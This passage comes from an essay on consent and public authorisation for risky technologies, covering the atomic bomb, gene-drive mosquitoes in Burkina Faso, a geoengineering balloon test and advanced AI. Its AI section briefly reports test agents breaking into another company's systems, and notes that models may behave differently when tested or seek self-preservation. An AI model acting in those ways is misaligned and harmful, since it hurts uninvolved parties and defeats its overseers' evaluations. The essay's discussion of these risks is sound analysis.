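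Each group's defence, that its own refusal would make little difference, is true only because the other groups would go ahead. Ten companies might all prefer that nobody build the machine, and each might still build it because it expects the other nine to. Each company is then right about its own refusal, but the ten together have caused the result. The defence gives them a reason to seek an agreement that would stop them all, as the biologists did in 1974. A group that uses the defence but resists every such agreement probably has some other reason for building.

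The claim that a rival is about to build the technology is often wrong. Inside Science reports that Germany had mostly given up on an atomic bomb by 1942, largely for practical reasons, while the Americans were still racing to beat it. Secrecy makes such mistakes likely, because each side has to guess what the other is doing, and a group that wants to continue has little incentive to check. Building the technology can also help the rival. The Soviet Union's first bomb, in 1949, closely followed an American design that spies had taken from Los Alamos.

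Some developers say they would build the technology more safely than their rivals. If this is true, it is a good reason for them to build it, and sometimes a decisive one. But each rival can make the same claim, and they cannot all be right.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams argues that each person is specially responsible for what he himself does. Williams imagines George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with much greater zeal. Anyone who looks only at consequences should probably tell George to take the job. Williams thought this left out George's responsibility for any weapons he makes, which remains his even if another man would otherwise have made them.

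A critic could say that George is protecting his own conscience at the expense of the people the weapons will kill. This criticism has some force, and it is why a scientist may be justified in building a terrible weapon to stop a worse government from having it first. But she would be relying on an emergency, as Dougherty's medic did when he moved the refugee without her consent. The scientist would still lack the consent of the people she puts at risk, even if a rival would have ignored them too.

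A group that uses an emergency to justify its decision also has to give up that justification when the emergency ends. In 1939, when Rotblat first realised that uranium could make an explosive chain reaction, he decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He left the project once he concluded that he had overestimated that threat. Most of his colleagues stayed, and they carried out the test ten weeks after Germany had surrendered.

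## What can take the place of consent: public approval, small steps and the power to stop

Rotblat could leave the bomb project when his reason for joining it had gone, but a society cannot give up a technology so easily. Collingridge (1980) explained why in *The social control of technology*. Early on, people can change a technology, but they know too little about its harmful effects to see the need. By the time they know enough, it has become part of the economy and of daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control, and later writers call it the Collingridge dilemma.

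Part of the difficulty is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct attempts to control it. The organisations that petitioned on Chisso's behalf in 1959 were such groups.

One response is to try to foresee the effects better. The Human Genome Project included a programme of research on its ethical and social implications. Van de Poel approves of such efforts but thinks that surprises will remain and that thrilling but unlikely scenarios may distract forecasters. His example is "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume the planet. Collingridge's answer was to keep technologies easy to change, so that people can correct mistakes they did not foresee.

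### What the power to stop is worth

Suppose a technology has a 0.7 probability of turning out well, with a benefit worth 10, and a 0.3 probability of turning out badly, with a harm worth −30. If people adopt it permanently, its expected value is 7 − 9 = −2, so they should turn it down. Now suppose they can detect a bad result and stop, with a total loss of 5, including the harm done by then and the expense of stopping. The expected value becomes 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. The ability to stop makes the technology worth adopting, even though people know no more about it beforehand.

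If the total loss from a bad result is C, the expected value is 7 − 0.3C, so the technology is worth trying if C is below about 23. Delay raises C. If C starts at 5 and doubles every year, people who stop in the third year lose 20, and the technology was still just worth trying. In the fourth year they would lose 40 by stopping, which is more than the harm of 30, so they would keep a technology they would never have adopted had they known how it would turn out, which is the lock-in described in the later half of Collingridge's dilemma.

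Stopping also has to work. If people notice a bad result and stop it in time with probability q, the expected value is −2 + 7.5q, so q must be above about 27 per cent for the technology to be worth trying. People may also stop a good technology by mistake. If they always stop a bad one but also stop a good one a fifth of the time, losing the benefit of 10 and a further 5, the expected value falls from 5.5 to 3.4.

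Like Kaldor's compensation test, the calculation is flawed because it adds everyone's gains and losses together. The loss of 5 may fall entirely on the first village to try the technology, and being able to stop does not mean that the village agreed to start. But the power to stop does give people a chance to refuse once they know more, which a patient in a drug trial has and the residents of Minamata lacked.

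### New technologies as experiments on society

Van de Poel builds an ethical framework on this idea. He calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it, which was true of Google's computerised glasses but is not true of a bridge of a familiar design. Introducing such a technology is an experiment on society whether or not anyone calls it one, and he would rather people ran the experiment deliberately. Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) contrasts the iPhone, which Apple could simply put on sale, with a revolutionary cancer drug, which would have needed a decade of trials.

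To find out what a responsible experiment requires, van de Poel examined three codes for research on human beings: the Nuremberg Code (written after the Nazi experiments), the Declaration of Helsinki, and the research approval criteria in the American regulations known as the Common Rule. He labelled each article with one or more of four principles from medical ethics, which are avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. Nearly every article fitted, though in two places he needed another label for rules about who is responsible. He then grouped similar rules and adapted them to technology. For example, the codes require a favourable balance of benefit and risk, but nobody can work out that balance for a technology with unknown effects, so he asks only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit.

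The result is a list of sixteen conditions, arranged here by purpose.

| Purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Learning | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor effects while protecting privacy; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Limiting harm | Be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain hazards; scale up gradually; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine society's resilience |
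| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits |
| Giving people a say | Inform them; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let them influence the experiment, including whether it stops; let them withdraw |
| Fairness | Protect vulnerable people, or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; reverse any harm or, failing that, compensate for it |

Van de Poel says each of these conditions holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he expects people to revise the list as they use it.

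Democratic approval is the main substitute for individual consent among the conditions. Van de Poel calls it a form of collective consent, but in the terms set out at the beginning it is authorisation, since it binds people who said no. He derives it from two medical rules, the patient's informed consent and review by an ethics committee. In medicine, however, the committee's approval is required in addition to each volunteer's consent and cannot replace it. The medical codes therefore support the part of the condition that comes from committee review, but not the claim that a collective decision can stand in for each person's own.

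Van de Poel calls this danger a tyranny of the majority. To guard against it, he also requires that people can influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and that it be fair. Letting people influence the experiment answers one of Hansson's complaints about consent, that people are asked to accept or reject a finished plan. It can also make the experiment safer. Asveld (2008), in *Respect for Autonomy and Technological Risks*, argues that laypeople often know their surroundings in detail and quickly notice anything unusual. For example, the mother whom Dr Harada dismissed at Minamata had noticed what the doctors missed.

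Withdrawal is harder to provide. A person can stop using a sunscreen that contains nanoparticles, but someone who lives beside a reactor can withdraw only by moving house, much as Hume's passenger could leave the ship only by jumping into the sea. If the reactor had to close whenever one resident withdrew, every resident would have a veto. *Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025), which examines trials of technology in streets, homes and online platforms, concludes that researchers cannot uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw in such settings without severely altering what they do. A population can still withdraw together by stopping the experiment for everyone, but someone has to hold the power to stop it.

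In a drug trial, the doctor has the power to stop, and she can use it because she stands outside the experiment. Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, argues that often nobody stands outside a new technology in this way. A power network or an air traffic system works only with suitable laws, operators and institutions, and the people who would have to stop it are part of the system. A government that licenses a plant may also tax it and depend on its output, as Japan's trade ministry depended on Chisso's output.

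The last condition, about reversing harm, gives the least protection against the worst harms. Money can make up for a lost catch of fish, but it cannot compensate people who have died, and a company that causes a large enough disaster may be unable to pay.

### How a village agreed to modified mosquitoes

Gene drives are hard to fit into this framework because they are meant to spread. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring, so one that harms the animal tends to disappear. A gene drive passes to nearly all of them and can spread through a wild population even if it makes the animals infertile. Target Malaria, a research consortium supported by the Gates Foundation, hopes to use one against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions* cites the World Health Organization's estimate that the disease killed 610,000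 people in 2024, and reports that the consortium hopes to begin field trials by 2030. Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito. Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* points out that nobody can recall the altered genes after a release, and that they may cross borders.

The consortium has therefore started with modified mosquitoes that carry no gene drive. On 1 July 2019 its researchers released about 6,400 sterile modified males and 8,500 unmodified mosquitoes in Bana, a village of about 130 family compounds in Burkina Faso. They wanted to learn how long the modified males lived and how far they flew. They did not expect the release to reduce malaria.

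Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues (2021), in *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso*, describe how the village agreed to the release. Researchers held 35 long interviews and 15 group discussions to find out who held power and who might go unheard. They developed a glossary with the villagers, explained the plan with printed pictures and a play, and agreed with them on how the village would make and record its decision. They listed people who could speak for the village, checked the list with women, young people and minority groups, and put it to a village-wide meeting. Four of these representatives then signed a form: the chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council.

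The signatures were a form of authorisation with a firmer basis than the petition at Minamata, because the village had confirmed who could speak for it and the signatories lived where the mosquitoes would fly. Villagers had also learned a good deal. The share of those surveyed who thought that all mosquitoes transmit malaria fell from 76 per cent in 2014 to 16 per cent by early 2019. But four months before the release, only 30 per cent could explain the role of swarms in mating, up from 3 per cent, and Pare Toe and colleagues list this among the things people needed to understand.

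The process also depended heavily on people who wanted the answer to be yes. The project assessed the village's readiness against 49 criteria, using three auditors, two of whom worked for Target Malaria. The auditors did report gaps in the project's analysis of how power relations might affect the decision. They also found that villagers who did casual work for the project had played an important part in teaching their neighbours about it. Moloo (2018), a critic, complained before the release that people heard about the project and gene drives only from Target Malaria. Volunteers in a drug trial usually hear about it from the researchers too, but they can ask their own doctors for a second opinion.

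Other mosquito projects have asked more people individually. Before releasing mosquitoes infected with *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less able to spread dengue, researchers in Vinh Luong, Vietnam, asked 370 households to sign a consent form. *Environmental factors influence the local establishment of Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* reports that all of them did. They may all have agreed freely, or some may have found it awkward to refuse. In Colombia, according to *Large-scale releases and establishment of wMel Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes*, surveys before the releases found between 80 and 97 per cent in favour. Researchers released the mosquitoes in the city of Bello even though a fifth of those surveyed there had not expressed support.

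### An agreement that people can end, and a release they cannot

In 2021 Target Malaria and two African research bodies published the results of a workshop on what to ask of communities before releasing gene-drive mosquitoes. The World Health Organization had already advised that individual consent is not appropriate for an open release, except from people who give blood samples or personal data. Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues (2021), in *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research*, report that the participants preferred the term "community agreement" to "consent", which they associated with clinical trials and individual rights. To them, "agreement" suggested a discussion in which communities help set the terms. They recognised that individuals in an agreeing community may be unable to opt out, and they wanted opponents to have ways to voice their objections.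 They also said that communities should have repeated chances to change the terms of an agreement or end it.

Letting a community withdraw its agreement is sensible for sterile mosquitoes, which leave no descendants. With a gene drive, the community could end the agreement, but the gene would go on spreading. The right to withdraw would lose its effect on release, just as people began to find out whether they wanted the drive. Some biologists are trying to design drives that fade out after a limited number of generations, the kind of solution Collingridge would have favoured. Until such a drive is shown to work, the small steps still lead to a large one. Early releases can teach researchers how mosquitoes behave and let villages judge the researchers, but a village that agrees to sterile mosquitoes has not yet agreed to a gene drive.

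The workshop also did not settle who counts as the community. Some participants thought everyone near a gene-drive release would be a bystander, since no person receives the intervention directly. Moloo argues that researchers would need consent from well beyond the village, because high winds can carry mosquitoes for hundreds of miles. Thizy and colleagues concede that such a large area may contain communities with little in common, and that nobody has worked out what to do if they disagree.

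### The 2025 release and the government that stopped it

In July 2025 two national agencies in Burkina Faso authorised the release of a second strain of mosquito. The males of this strain father almost only sons but carry no gene drive. An ethics committee approved the release, and Target Malaria (2025) says the communities at its field sites had agreed. Researchers released about 16,000 of these males on 11 August in the village of Souroukoudingan.

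A week later police raided the research institute. *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) reports that they sealed offices and laboratories as crime scenes and searched the staff for mosquitoes hidden in their pockets. On 22 August the research ministry announced the end of the whole project. The same ministry supervises the biosafety agency that had permitted the work six weeks earlier. The researchers killed their remaining mosquitoes, and the government sent a team to spray the village with insecticide.

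Opponents had campaigned against the release. Kupferschmidt attributes the raid to a disinformation campaign and reports that the government cited a lack of public support. According to UA.News, the government also cited biosafety, the project's limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a coalition that monitors biotechnology in Burkina Faso, wants a moratorium because reducing mosquito populations could have unpredictable effects on the environment. That concern is reasonable for a gene drive, but much less reasonable for a single release of mosquitoes that don't carry one.

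The project had given most of its attention to the people nearest its work. Before the 2019 release, its staff met the villagers of Bana as often as weekly at critical times. They approached the wider public later and less often, through radio and newspapers. This fits the usual principle that those most affected should have the most say, but it may have left the project with few defenders when the dispute became national. Two days after the raid, *Building trust, talent and technology to defeat malaria* (News Ghana, 2025), an article for World Mosquito Day, quoted the project's head of engagement in Burkina Faso calling its model a "blueprint for responsible research".

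The state ended the experiment within eleven days, and could do so because the researchers had chosen mosquitoes without a drive. A supporter of van de Poel's framework could say this shows that the power to stop worked, but a week was hardly long enough for monitoring to show whether the release was doing harm. If it was harmless, stopping it was a mistake of the kind that reduced the value from 5.5 to 3.4, and may delay the fight against a disease that kills some 14,000 people a year in Burkina Faso. *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) reports that the decision also disrupted scientists' plans in Uganda.

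It is also hard to say which decision had the better authority. Four people can perhaps speak for a village, but they cannot accept a programme on behalf of a country, so a national government has a good claim to make the final decision on anything that may lead to a gene drive. But this government came to power in a military coup in 2022. Van de Poel's condition requires approval by democratically legitimate bodies, and neither the permits nor the order to stop came from an elected government.

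### A balloon over northern Sweden

Stopping was the main issue in a dispute over solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with fine particles high in the atmosphere. In 2021 a Harvard group planned a balloon flight near Kiruna in northern Sweden for its Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. The first flight would have tested the equipment and released nothing. On later flights the group wanted to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust, far too little to affect the weather, and measure how it behaved.

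In February the Saami Council, which represents organisations of the Saami, the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and neighbouring parts of Finland and Russia, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking for the flight to be cancelled. They complained that the project had arranged the flight without talking to the Saami, the Swedish authorities or the Swedish public, and that nobody from Sweden sat on the committee advising Harvard on whether to proceed. They also objected to geoengineering itself as a dangerous distraction from cutting emissions. In March the committee recommended waiting until the project had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard abandoned the experiment in 2024.

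Whether the Saami had anything to consent to depends on how one describes the flight. It put them at hardly any risk as a balloon test, but it concerned them a great deal as the start of a programme that might one day change the climate in which they herd reindeer. They were refusing that programme. Sigal Samuel made a similar distinction between using a chatbot and agreeing to AGI.

Both supporters and opponents of SCoPEx could appeal to the control dilemma. A supporter could say that the dilemma is a reason to take a harmless first step, since refusing it leaves everyone ignorant. An opponent could say that each step creates careers, budgets and expectations that make the next one harder to refuse, so the time to object is at the beginning. The opponent's worry is reasonable, but it would count equally against research that might show geoengineering to be too dangerous to use. Asking people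 in Sweden before booking the flight would have been a modest precaution, and the researchers might have learned earlier that they should look elsewhere.

Small steps may also reveal too little. Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2010 that testing how stratospheric particles affect the climate would require something close to full-scale use, because normal variation in the weather would hide a small effect. A society might be able to stop with little harm in the first few years, but stopping would become more dangerous with time. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, and if they had been hiding decades of warming, much of that warming would then arrive quickly.

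Pak-Hang Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016) examines what consent to geoengineering could mean. Under the Oxford Principles, an influential set of rules for geoengineering that British academics proposed in 2009, researchers should ideally obtain the prior informed consent of the people their work affects. Wong observes that writers often demand consent without saying which kind they mean, and he considers explicit, implied and hypothetical consent in turn.

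Explicit, implied and hypothetical consent each run into a difficulty familiar from smaller cases. If every government had to agree explicitly, one could refuse cooling that another needed to survive its summers. Consent can't be inferred from people's decision to stay, because nobody can leave the atmosphere. Hypothetical consent requires principles that everyone would accept, and a country that expected to lose its monsoon rains would be unlikely to accept the same ones as a country that expected milder heatwaves. Explicit agreement among governments is still the most plausible of the three if it doesn't have to be unanimous, but it would then be authorisation rather than consent. It would also leave out people whose governments don't represent them, which was the Saami Council's complaint.

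### What happened when the public decided

Governments have sometimes put a technology to the public directly, either in a referendum or through a smaller group that studies the question.

| Case | Who took part | What they favoured | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | Voters in a referendum; turnout 64% | 50.5% voted against opening a finished nuclear power station | Binding; the station never opened |
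| Sweden, 1980 | Voters in a referendum; turnout 76% | Three plans on offer, all of which ended nuclear power eventually | Advisory; Parliament set 2010 as the end date and later dropped it |
| Britain, 2003 | About 37,000 people who returned questionnaires in a debate on genetically modified crops | Most opposed the crops | Advisory; the government approved one type of maize in principle, but its maker withdrew it |
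| Switzerland, 2005 | Voters in a referendum; turnout 42% | 55.7% voted for a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops | Binding; Parliament has extended the ban repeatedly |
| South Korea, 2017 | 471 citizens selected to resemble the population | 59.5% favoured finishing two nuclear reactors | The government had promised to respect the result, and did |

These cases show that it is practical to let the public decide on a technology, and that the public does not always refuse. In South Korea, over a third of people were undecided in the first survey, but most of the citizens who took part had made up their minds after a month of study that included arguments from both sides. They could also choose to go ahead while still having reservations about nuclear power, and a majority recommended that the country reduce its use in the long run.

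The votes were often badly timed. Austria had already built its power station, so refusing it meant writing off the whole cost, and the margin was only about 30,000 votes. South Korea had completed nearly 30 per cent of the work on its reactors. An earlier vote would have been cheaper to act on, though voters would have known less. Switzerland's ban handles this trade-off better than the others because it expires unless Parliament renews it, so each renewal is a chance to consider what people have learned. But the ban also prevents Swiss farmers from gaining experience that might change people's minds.

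A consultation can also be staged. No option on the Swedish ballot let voters keep nuclear power indefinitely. In Britain, most of the people who filled in questionnaires had chosen to join the debate, and a separate survey of a representative sample found many more who were undecided. Staged participation can be worse than none, since it lets a developer claim an approval that people never gave. One can test for it by asking who chose the options, whether people heard from anyone besides the sponsor, and what the sponsor had promised to do if they said no. South Korea's process does well on all three questions. Bana's does badly on the second but well on the third, because Target Malaria had promised to do nothing there without the village's agreement.

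Some philosophers doubt that the public needs to take part at all. *Public Participation, Legitimate Political Decisions, and Controversial Technologies* (Landes, Andersen and Kappel, 2017) introduces a collection of papers on the question. In one, Andreas Christiansen and colleagues argue that theories of political legitimacy give little support to the idea that controversial science requires public participation. Another reports that people divide over some risks according to their cultural values, and that being better at science does not bring them closer to the experts. In a third, Robert Talisse warns that discussion can push groups towards extremes. Landes and colleagues add that genetically modified crops might mainly help people in poorer countries and future generations, who have no part in a European debate. Likewise, the people in hot countries whom geoengineering might protect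 had no voice in the dispute at Kiruna.

These are good reasons not to treat every refusal as wise, but they do not show that experts should decide instead, because whether a danger is worth accepting depends on values as well as facts. An elected parliament can authorise many technologies without a special vote, as Finland's did with its repository. The case for asking people directly is stronger when a technology will be hard to stop, because voters will not be able to correct the decision at a later election.

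Even a well-run public decision can sacrifice a minority. If 471 citizens represent a country of 51 million, a district of 10,000 people beside a reactor can expect less than a tenth of a seat. A referendum gives them 10,000 votes out of tens of millions. Van de Poel relies on fair distribution and special protection for vulnerable people to prevent this, but these safeguards do little if the same majority decides what is fair. Courts are more independent, though Japan's Supreme Court did not rule on the government's failure at Minamata until 45 years after the discharge should have been restricted.

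The most reliable protection is to give the exposed group some power to refuse, but this restores part of the veto that public approval was meant to replace. That is tolerable when the group is small and clearly defined and the country has alternatives. If Eurajoki had refused the repository, Finland could have looked for another municipality. A gene drive that crosses borders or particles that circle the earth cannot be confined to places that accept them, so any one community with the power to refuse them would be deciding for everyone else.

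## Advanced AI: what its developers have asked and what the public has answered

Unlike Target Malaria, the companies that build advanced AI cannot identify a particular village that their work will affect, because a system that escaped their control could do harm anywhere. Some of their leaders think such a system could kill everyone. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. That year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the risk at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to Häggström's essay that discusses the Trinity test.

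People who share this fear think engineers can build machines far better than humans at the kinds of thinking that bring power, and may do so soon. Nobody yet knows how to make sure such a machine pursues the goals its makers intended. Almost any other goal would give it a reason to protect itself and gather resources, and people could be in its way.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save only five minutes and have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car.

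Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Nobody had a reliable figure for the chance that GPT-5 would cause a disaster. The possible benefits and harms were both far greater than in the driver's case, since the model might help millions of people but eight billion lives were at risk. Unlike the driver, who had asked his passengers, Altman had asked almost nobody. Häggström thinks all these differences make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's.

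OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the essay's date, and no catastrophe followed. That is weak evidence that the release was safe, because a driver who jumps the gap also lands safely 99 times in 100.

Asking the passengers may not solve the problem. Like Hansson, Häggström thinks that giving everyone a veto would stop every large project and that anything less is not informed consent.

He still says it would be wrong for the companies to go ahead without "democratically legitimate collective consent". Even if nothing goes wrong, he expects their plans to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform the rest of society. He wants elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters understand them, though such elections would give authorisation rather than consent. In August 2025 he thought that the risks were not a central issue and that voters did not understand them.

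Voters would also need to know what they were authorising, and Häggström doubts that developers can tell them. Companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release, but no finite set of tests covers everything that users will try. A capable model may also behave differently during testing. Staff have to run a model to test it, so they are exposed to any danger it poses before they know what it is. An honest developer could disclose these problems but could not give voters a risk estimate they had good reason to trust.

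### How much risk a person would accept

A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Häggström takes that figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd results. Crossing a street, for example, also has some minute chance of setting off a global disaster, but nobody should stay home for that reason.

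In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept to continue developing AI. He gave his own as 2 per cent, because AI might save humanity from other threats. That is over 6,000 times the limit of three in a million that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the first atomic bomb. Häggström does not give his own number, but he says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

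He also warns against applying the number to one release at a time. If each release has an independent probability *p* of ending humanity, the chance of surviving *n* of them is

S = (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 2 per cent, the chance of surviving ten releases is 82 per cent, and the chance of surviving 35 is 49 per cent. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. Several companies release new models every year, and each could stay within a limit of 2 per cent per release while their combined risk rose far above 2 per cent.

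The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which they may not be. They may all depend on whether today's training methods can produce a trustworthy system at all. If so, people could learn something about the later releases from the early ones, and the total risk could be much lower than 51 per cent. But later models are more capable, so surviving the earlier ones offers limited reassurance. Either way, Aaronson meant his limit to apply to the whole course of AI development.

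A Faust parameter is also only one person's limit, and if a company released a model that endangered Aaronson, it would endanger other people too. Using the median person's limit would expose nearly half of people to more risk than they would accept.

### Who is exposed and who is responsible

Most people do not use the companies' products. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven. Using a chatbot does not mean accepting the project behind it, but even if it did, some seven billion people would not have accepted OpenAI's. Bystanders have already been harmed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test.

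In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who is most vulnerable to AI and who is most responsible for preventing harm. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see one another's answers, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and covered 24 kinds of risk, including fraud, loss of privacy, and weapons.

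The experts rated users and "affected stakeholders" the most vulnerable, at 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Affected stakeholders are members of the public, consumers and employees whom AI affects whether or not they use it. The experts gave these people only 2 or 3 out of 5 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for responsibility and 3 or 4 for vulnerability, since a disaster could bring them lawsuits and regulation but less direct harm. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for responsibility.

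This division is common in dangerous industries. Passengers die in air crashes, but preventing crashes is up to engineers and regulators. Saeri and colleagues point out that mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability give the people responsible for safety in aviation strong reasons to take care, whereas such rules for AI are new or missing. A developer that slows down to make its system safer pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to others, so this arrangement, like Hansson's imaginary factory, is not a trade.

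The study's probabilities should be read with more caution than its findings about responsibility. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at designing weapons, the figure was 21.5 per cent, falling to 12 per cent if they took practical and affordable precautions. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy on a similar scale. The experts may therefore have had different harms in mind, and a financial loss of that size is far less severe than extinction. Forecasters in an earlier tournament that the study cites put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent.

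### What the developers say in their own defence

Developers argue that refusing to build AI would also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out how far such benefits could justify the risk to people now alive. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Bostrom thinks building it is more like having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette, since everyone now alive is going to die of something.

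In the simplest version of his argument, an average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep people's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and they would live about 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, with probability *p*, everyone dies at once. Building it therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *p* is below about 97 per cent.

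Much depends on the 1,400 years. If people would value at most another 100 years, someone with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 60 per cent, but a child with 75 left should accept no more than 25 per cent. Bostrom's fuller models allow for people who care less about each extra year, and for safety research that makes waiting worthwhile. In many of them, the best course is to quickly reach the ability to build superintelligence, then pause briefly before putting it fully to use. He deliberately leaves out future generations, whose loss would make extinction much worse.

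The argument can also support a delay. About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of those alive. If each of them would otherwise have shared in the long lives that AI might bring, a year's delay would, on balance, benefit people now alive if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If it lowered the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, waiting would be better even by Bostrom's reasoning.

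Bostrom's comparison with surgery also brings back the question of consent, because a surgeon still needs the patient's permission. His figures give people a reason to consent but don't establish that anyone has.

Competition is the developers' other main argument. Amodei thinks that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian states would build the technology instead. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies made a related point in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and two of his co-founders. According to Fortune (2026), the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed.

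The letter says that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and it asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI that automates AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures and notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026) that the letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signatories were at least asking for a way to make an agreement that would bind everyone, which counts in favour of their sincerity. Altman also said that slowing down as models become more capable was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

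Others doubt that the race requires what the companies say it does. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that at most one country could win and it might not be the United States, that the race could start a war, and that both sides could lose control of what they build. The three researchers see little sign so far that China is determined to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, talk of a race may help create one. President Trump, however, has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

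### What Amodei wants the law to do

In his September essay, Amodei went further than the letter and called for companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a more capable group of agents might do. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company, coordinating the pace of development among democracies, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026) reports that Altman promised to accept evaluators as well.

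Amodei wrote that society "must have a say in how this technology is used" and that going more slowly would leave more time for public debate. Having a say in how AI is used gives the public less control than deciding whether companies build it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build it, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to. This is a fair objection to any calculation that treats *p* as fixed, including the one for 35 releases. But the public may still refuse a risk that skilled developers can reduce, and less skilled developers are building AI too.

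Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This leaves the company to judge whether the danger has become too great. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work will make the risks acceptable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

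Amodei would leave some of the judgement to others. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his proposals for American law, which include independent safety tests, government power to block models that fail them, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The power to block a model would let the government refuse it, which disclosure alone does not. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that Anthropic has meanwhile imposed a wait on itself, but of only 14 days. It also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The company had just sold shares to the public for the first time, so it now also answers to investors who may lose money when it waits.

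### Critics who reject the talk of extinction

Some critics think the argument about extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. The Indian Express reports that when a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell objected that it neglected present misuse in favour of hypothetical threats. Warning of a future superintelligence may also make a company's product sound more powerful than it is, and draw attention away from the people whose work the company used without asking.

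Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. If they are right, people face uncertainty rather than risk, and there is no known probability to compare with a Faust parameter. Their argument weakens both Häggström's double-digit percentages and any assurance that the chance of extinction is negligible, and it does so equally.

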